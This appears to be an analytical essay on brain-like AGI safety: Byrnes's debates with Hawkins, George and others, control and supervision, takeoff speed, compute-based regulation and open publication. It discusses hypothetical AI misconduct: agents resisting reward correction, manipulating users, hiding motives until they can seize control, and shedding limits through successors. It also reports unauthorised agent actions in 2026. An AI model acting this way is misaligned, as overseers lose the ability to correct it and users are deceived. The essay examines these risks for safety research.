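Byrnes, in *Book review*, credits Hawkins with first interesting him in neuroscience as a path to AGI. They disagree about what happens after someone builds the map. A map can't cure a disease or run a factory, so its owners will want to add something that chooses actions. Even learning requires choices, such as where to move a sensor or which experiment to run. Monty makes such choices with a simple rule for telling objects apart, but a machine that did scientific research would need much more flexible goals. Hawkins is right that a drive to dominate would not appear just because a machine was intelligent. But instrumental convergence does not require that drive, and could arise from an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, if the machine pursued it over a long time and with few other concerns.

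Someone could avoid this by using the machine only to answer questions. Language models suggest that this can work for a while, since a model that has only learned to predict text is fairly close to Hawkins's map. But the restraint probably wouldn't last long, because developers soon trained language models to carry out tasks on their own.

Silver and Sutton argue that their experience-driven agents are easier to correct because user feedback can adjust the agents' rewards. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use too many resources, signs of human concern could change its reward before it did serious damage. Byrnes disputes this in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), arguing that an agent that can foresee the change has a reason to prevent it, because the change would make things worse by its current reward.

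Their example of a fitness adviser shows both sides of the argument. A weak agent might learn to recommend that users shake their wrists, which raises the step count. Users would notice that they were no fitter and complain, and the agent would change its advice. A much more persuasive agent could instead convince them that they were getting fitter. User feedback therefore corrects an agent only while pleasing users honestly is easier than manipulating them.

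### Would the good behaviour of language models carry over?

Language models seem to contradict Byrnes's argument, because they usually interpret instructions sensibly. When asked for paperclips, they don't plan to seize the world's steel supply. Byrnes agrees that they behave well, and finds it implausible that this is merely a front for scheming. He attributes it to imitation. Text in which people behave well seldom goes on to describe a ruthless plot, so a model that learns to predict such text picks up the good behaviour without being rewarded for kindness.

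He estimates that 99 per cent of a language model's competent behaviour comes from this process, and illustrates it with made-up probabilities of producing a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings of its answers | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 30% |

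Learning to predict text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later stages multiply it by another 300. Measured in factors of ten, imitation accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. But even if these numbers were right, they would only measure the sources of a model's ability. A relatively small amount of later training could still change the goals the model uses that ability to pursue.

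Training language models on ratings favours friendly behaviour, and developers limit how far it can move a model away from its pretrained behaviour. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers favours whatever succeeds, which can include cheating. Byrnes therefore expects language models to become less trustworthy as they depend more on reinforcement. A brain-like AGI would start without imitative pretraining, so on his account it would have no good behaviour for the rewards to weaken. He doesn't recommend language models as a safe alternative, and he doubts that they can reach AGI. If they did, he thinks it would probably be through more reinforcement and continual learning, which would remove most of the reasons they behave well now.

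In 2026, agents built on language models took several serious actions that nobody had authorised. This fits Byrnes's warning about reinforcement, but it also makes the contrast between language models and brain-like AGI less sharp than he suggests.

Other researchers expect safety methods to transfer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Byrnes that language models and systems like MuZero can differ greatly in how hard they are to align. But he thinks developers could still use training on human ratings, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), and control (restricting and monitoring an AI in case it is misaligned). He also expects weaker versions of any new kind of AGI to come first, perhaps with language models as components, so researchers could practise on them.

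Byrnes thinks ratings work for language models because developers use them to gently adjust behaviour the models already have. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from rewards, and training that strong would lead it to exploit any errors in the ratings. He also doubts that a trusted, weaker AI could supervise a stronger one that keeps learning. If the stronger AI had spent six months planning a company, the supervisor would need to learn most of what that AI knew to judge a single decision.

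These difficulties are real, but they don't make supervision useless. An auditor can find a forged invoice without being able to run the company. Control also has an advantage that Byrnes's objections don't remove, since restrictions on an agent's access can work whether it learned by imitation or by reward. It would be difficult to keep those restrictions secure against an agent that could find flaws its designers had missed.

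### Rewards modelled on human social instincts

Byrnes would prefer to find out how the brain makes people care about one another, then adapt that mechanism for AGI. He guesses that the relevant part of the human reward function would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Most rewards in AI today depend on what an agent does or what happens as a result. Byrnes calls these "behaviorist", and thinks human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking. For example, someone can feel guilty while planning a theft, before anyone could have caught them. Such a reward might distinguish an agent that doesn't want to do harm from one that only avoids getting caught.

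Nobody has found the code, and finding it might not be enough. Byrnes says that, for all he knows, kindness requires a childhood in a human body, among people, at human speed. Whatever environment programmers provide, an AGI that keeps learning will later adapt to the real world, much as adult children often drop their parents' habits. People with normal social instincts still act selfishly, so an exact copy of human rewards would reproduce the motives behind crime and war as well as friendship.

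Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts raises the same questions on a smaller scale. It may be a good place to start, because neuroscientists know more about parenting in rodents than about justice in people. But mothers also control their babies and overrule their wishes, and few adults would want an AI to treat them that way.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes also calls for a research field for designing reward functions, because reinforcement learning researchers have paid far more attention to maximising rewards than to choosing them. Such a field seems worthwhile even if he is wrong about the brain, since it could improve any agent trained on rewards.

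### Limiting what the system wants

Engineers could instead try to build an AGI that wants only to complete a narrow task, or has no preferences about the distant future. Byrnes thinks an AGI without long-term preferences would accomplish little, because ambitious projects require someone to want the result. A less careful company could then overtake the one that built it. Engineers could also penalise unfamiliar plans, but a strong penalty would discourage the new ideas that make an AGI useful.

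He is more hopeful about mixed preferences, because people have them and still invented science. Much depends on exactly what the AI wants. An AI that wants a person to end up with power might lock them somewhere safe, take control of the world and hand it over later. But an AI that wants the person to *stay* in control the whole time would have to accept their corrections.

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, doubts that all such limits would last. Someone who hates touching insects might build a robot to pick them up, and an AI that refuses to kill might build a successor without that rule. Greenblatt replied that an AI with real integrity would want its successors to have it too. That seems right for some values, such as loyalty, if the AI truly holds them. But engineers would still have to work out how to instil those values and check that they had succeeded.

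### Looking inside, and the case for neuroscience

Interpretability could help with that check. A brain-like AGI might have an advantage over a language model here, because engineers would know which part of the program was the critic. If they could read what the critic assigned high value to, they wouldn't need to guess the AGI's goals from its behaviour. Byrnes supports this research but warns against relying on it alone. The world model could contain millions of unlabelled entries, and some, like a charismatic salesperson's instincts, may have no simple description. The AGI would also keep changing, so engineers would have to pause it repeatedly to inspect it, while competitors kept theirs running.

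Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose a wider programme in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They see the brain as a useful model because people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely and can cooperate. Their suggestions include copying how the senses represent the world, training AI on recordings of brain activity, building detailed simulations of animals, inferring the brain's cost functions, and using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks.

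These projects address different dangers. Better perception might stop a car from misreading an altered road sign, and there is some evidence that imitating the brain can improve perception. Li and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to represent pictures more as a mouse's visual cortex does, and it became more resistant to noise and to deliberately misleading images. But better perception has little to do with whether a machine would care about the people it recognised. Inferring the brain's cost functions is closer to what Byrnes wants, but it is also one of the hardest items on the list. Research that explains how people become kind could also explain how they learn, and engineers might be able to use the learning algorithm first.

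Astera makes a similar case for its own research. McCaleb wrote that principles from biology could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". This could make an AGI easier to understand, because its concepts and mistakes would be more familiar, but it would not necessarily give the AGI better goals. A con artist, for example, thinks much as his victims do, which helps him deceive them. To address Byrnes's worry, Astera's researchers would need to copy whatever makes humans care about others, but Astera's published AGI plans so far concentrate on planning, memory and learning.

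## Could such an AGI arrive suddenly, and who should control the research?

Researchers would need time to develop safe rewards, tools for inspecting an AGI's goals and secure restrictions. How much time they have depends partly on how fast brain-like AGI could go from a laboratory curiosity to something people can't control. Byrnes thinks this might take less than two years and could happen inside one small group.

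### One missing algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends an idea that he says most AI safety researchers now dismiss. "Foom" is slang for a sudden jump to superhuman intelligence, and in the classic story it happens on a computer in someone's basement. He argues as follows:

1. *A fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists.* The design of the human brain fits in a small genome and evolved quickly from that of an ape. Without further changes, it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.
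2. *The algorithm needs little computing power.* Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system and even train it, with a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022.
3. *Most of the work comes before anyone is impressed.* Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like learner would have to work its way up from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Until it could do something that language models can't, few people would care about it.
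4. *After that, improvement is easy.* Developers could add simulated neurons, run the system faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, reports that Dileep George hoped to have 30 researchers at Astera by the end of the year. A team of that size would do 30 person-years of work, Byrnes's upper estimate, in one year.

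He compares his view with others by using a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Many people who expect a sudden jump think AI will take over AI research, which would greatly increase optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the AI. Byrnes instead expects low recalcitrance, meaning that the AI will be easy to improve. Fifteen people could cross a gap of 30 person-years in two years, but a gap of 3 million person-years would take them 200,000 years, and only an enormous workforce of AIs could cross it soon.

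The human brain is good evidence for the first step, but it doesn't show that the last stage of research would be short. That claim depends on the third step, which critics dispute most.

### The case for gradual progress

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Deep learning, by contrast, took decades to get from backpropagation to useful language models, and each generation of models was a product that outsiders could test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Forbes that AGI will need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", not a single large one.

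A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that a new method would probably develop as language models did. Someone could explain the core of a language model in 30 pages, yet it took years of research to make these models work well. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient too. The commenter therefore expects a company with a large cluster to build a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

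The reply also uses Go to estimate how much extra computation lies between a skilled human and a clearly superhuman machine. It puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and the machine 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5. If ten times the computation raises a program's skill by *r* standard deviations, then

extra computation needed = 10^(5.5/*r*)

The commenter estimates that *r* was between 2 and 4 for AlphaZero, which in the formula gives 24 to 560 times as much computation. The commenter's own rough range is 30 to 300. For future AI near the level of the best humans, the commenter expects *r* to be about 1.2, which gives nearly 40,000 times as much. A system that reached skilled-human level with Byrnes's low estimate of 2 × 10²² operations would then need about 8 × 10²⁶ to become clearly superhuman. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and the hardware for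 this last stage would no longer fit in a basement. However, better algorithms could reduce this figure, and Go may be a poor guide to general intelligence.

Another commenter points out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm may therefore combine perhaps 20 innovations, and an AI with only some of them would already be useful. A third answers that engineers might not discover these innovations in a helpful order. A modern steam engine copied one part at a time might not run until the last part was in place.

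Critics also expect developers to combine a half-finished brain-like algorithm with imitation of human text, so that it becomes useful sooner and improves more smoothly. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning, because a person who automatically repeats what others say learns less than one who notices her confusion and asks what they mean. But the original AlphaGo started by imitating human games, and developers have a strong commercial reason to try the same with any new method.

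A language model might also find the missing algorithm, though Byrnes expects these models to remain research tools, much like search engines. If he is wrong, the discovery will probably happen at a large company, where outsiders have a better chance of noticing.

Gradual progress seems more likely on this evidence, but it may still be fast. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* rejects a ten-thousandfold improvement within days, but worries about a hundredfold one over 6 to 12 months, before the need for new hardware slows progress. Most governments could not write and enforce a law in that time.

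### Would rules based on computing power apply?

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need the most scrutiny. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. If brain-like AGI learned as efficiently as a person, its training could fall below both thresholds. The table assumes ten leading data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second continuously.

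| Estimate for training a human-level system | Operations | Share of the EU threshold | Time on ten chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 23 days |
| A commenter's figure for a human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 3% | 11 months |
| A lifetime at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second | 10²⁴ | 10% | 3 years |

Byrnes expects that once the algorithm is public, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to use it. Even if governments monitored every large data centre, they would miss most of these groups.

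The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The Act's criteria include how well the model performs on benchmarks, how autonomous it is, whether it can learn new and distinct tasks, which tools it can use and how many people use it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The Act also regulates high-risk uses, such as hiring, regardless of how much computation went into the system.

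The criterion about learning new tasks fits brain-like AGI very well. But the Commission can apply it only to a model it knows about, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Byrnes expects the dangerous period to come during that research. With so little computing power to pay for, a small group would have no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers might prefer improving the system to selling it. A law covering this case would have to impose duties when a laboratory's system first showed certain abilities, even if the laboratory did not plan to release it.

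### George and Byrnes

Dileep George and Byrnes both think that the cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is a more likely route to AGI than language models are. George compares the makers of language models to the airship companies of the early 1900s, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. He wants to discover the algorithm, but Byrnes wants someone to work out how to give such a machine safe motives before anyone discovers it.

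In a podcast interview he gave while working at DeepMind, George said AGI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and adapt. He wants AI to serve people and remain a tool. Byrnes raised three main objections in a long reply.

One concern was that most of the gradual development George expects would pass unnoticed, because few people pay attention to a new algorithm while it works badly. Society could start adapting only when the algorithm caused obvious trouble, and by then it might be a couple of years or less from escaping human control.

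Byrnes also argued that danger can grow without causing more problems along the way. Officers planning a coup act loyal until they expect to win, and an AGI with bad motives could hide them in the same way.

Byrnes argued that owners would have strong reasons to give AI more independence instead of keeping it as a tool. Someone who told thousands of AGIs to found companies by themselves could make far more money than someone who used an AGI as an adviser while founding one company. An owner who tried to check every decision would move more slowly than a competitor who checked less. Laws might require a human director, but the director could simply sign whatever the AGI decided.

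George's approach has worked for many technologies, and it is hard to design safeguards for a machine nobody has invented. Byrnes answers that researchers can already study the brain. It makes sense to start planning now, because waiting could be disastrous if Byrnes is right, while planning early would waste some effort if George is right. This conclusion is weaker than Byrnes's, because it would allow a laboratory to study motives and the cortex at the same time.

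The two now have ties to the same institute, since Byrnes is a research fellow at Astera.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

Astera has one of the strictest open science policies of any research funder. Its researchers must publish their code, data and other results as soon as they are ready for reuse, under licences that let almost anyone use them. McCaleb argues that many groups working openly will make better progress on AGI than a few that keep their insights private. Goertzel's argument for decentralised AGI is more political, since he fears that a few central bodies could control the technology.

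Astera promises to release everything it funds, but elsewhere it allows some exceptions. It acknowledges in *Neuro & AGI* that AI could destroy what humans care about, and it says in *AI Safety* that it considers possible harms before releasing code or results. Its policy is to handle data with security implications case by case, and it tells its AI teams that they don't need to publish to justify their work. These statements leave unclear which discoveries Astera would withhold and who would decide.

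Byrnes wants researchers to be selective about what they study as well as what they publish. He wants neuroscientists to speed up work on the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks human social drives originate, and to leave the details of the cortex's learning algorithm alone. He doesn't expect the law to enforce this. The United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the restrictions turned out to be unconstitutional.

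Secrecy also has drawbacks, some of which Byrnes acknowledges. If one group hid a powerful algorithm, outsiders could not assess its risks or help make it safe. The group would also gain the kind of power Goertzel fears. Byrnes thinks a secretive group far ahead of its rivals could use its lead to test its system carefully, but only for months at best.

The history of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model supports both sides. Because Sapient Intelligence published its work, ARC Prize could show that the brain-inspired modules contributed little, and Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau could publish a smaller and better version within four months. Both results were welcome for a puzzle solver, but Byrnes fears that kind of rapid improvement by others if the published algorithm is close to AGI.

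*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise on releasing model weights, in which each model's openness would depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks. This is harder to apply to an idea about the cortex, because researchers can't test an algorithm's risks before it works or recall a paper once it is published. But a laboratory could decide in advance which results would make it stop and seek outside advice before publishing. One such result might be a system that learned several unrelated tasks about as quickly as a person.

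### China and the calls to slow down

Any restraint would have to work across borders. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined hundreds of Chinese and English papers on brain-inspired AI. Its *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* concludes that China is pursuing broadly capable AI as state policy, and that credible scientists there have a mandate to gain a "first mover advantage". These scientists want to reproduce reasoning, creativity and common sense, as well as emotion and motivation.

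Papers are good evidence of what researchers intend, but not of how close they are to succeeding. A state that wants to be first is also unlikely to heed Byrnes's request to avoid research on the cortex. Still, CSET could do this study only because the scientists had published their work, and it argues that international agreements based on trust depend on such access to research. If researchers everywhere hid their most important findings, each country would know less about its rivals and might race harder out of fear.

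Most calls in 2026 to slow down concerned large companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

A laboratory with 30 researchers could also host an evaluator at little cost, but the evaluator would need different tests, because a system that keeps learning might fail a task on Monday and work out how to do it by Friday. It is also unclear whether small laboratories would think such appeals apply to them. Byrnes complains that campaigns against language models can even help researchers who want to replace these models, since those researchers present their own work as safer. McCaleb's announcement does this by citing the unsolved safety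 problems of current systems as a reason to study the brain.

Funders may have more influence over these groups than computing rules do. Astera depends on McCaleb, and Flourish on a few investors, including Bezos. These funders could insist on an outside evaluator, a plan for the system's motives and a review before publication of any major advance. Such conditions would not stop a hobbyist who already had the algorithm, but they could affect the well-funded laboratories that are trying to find it.
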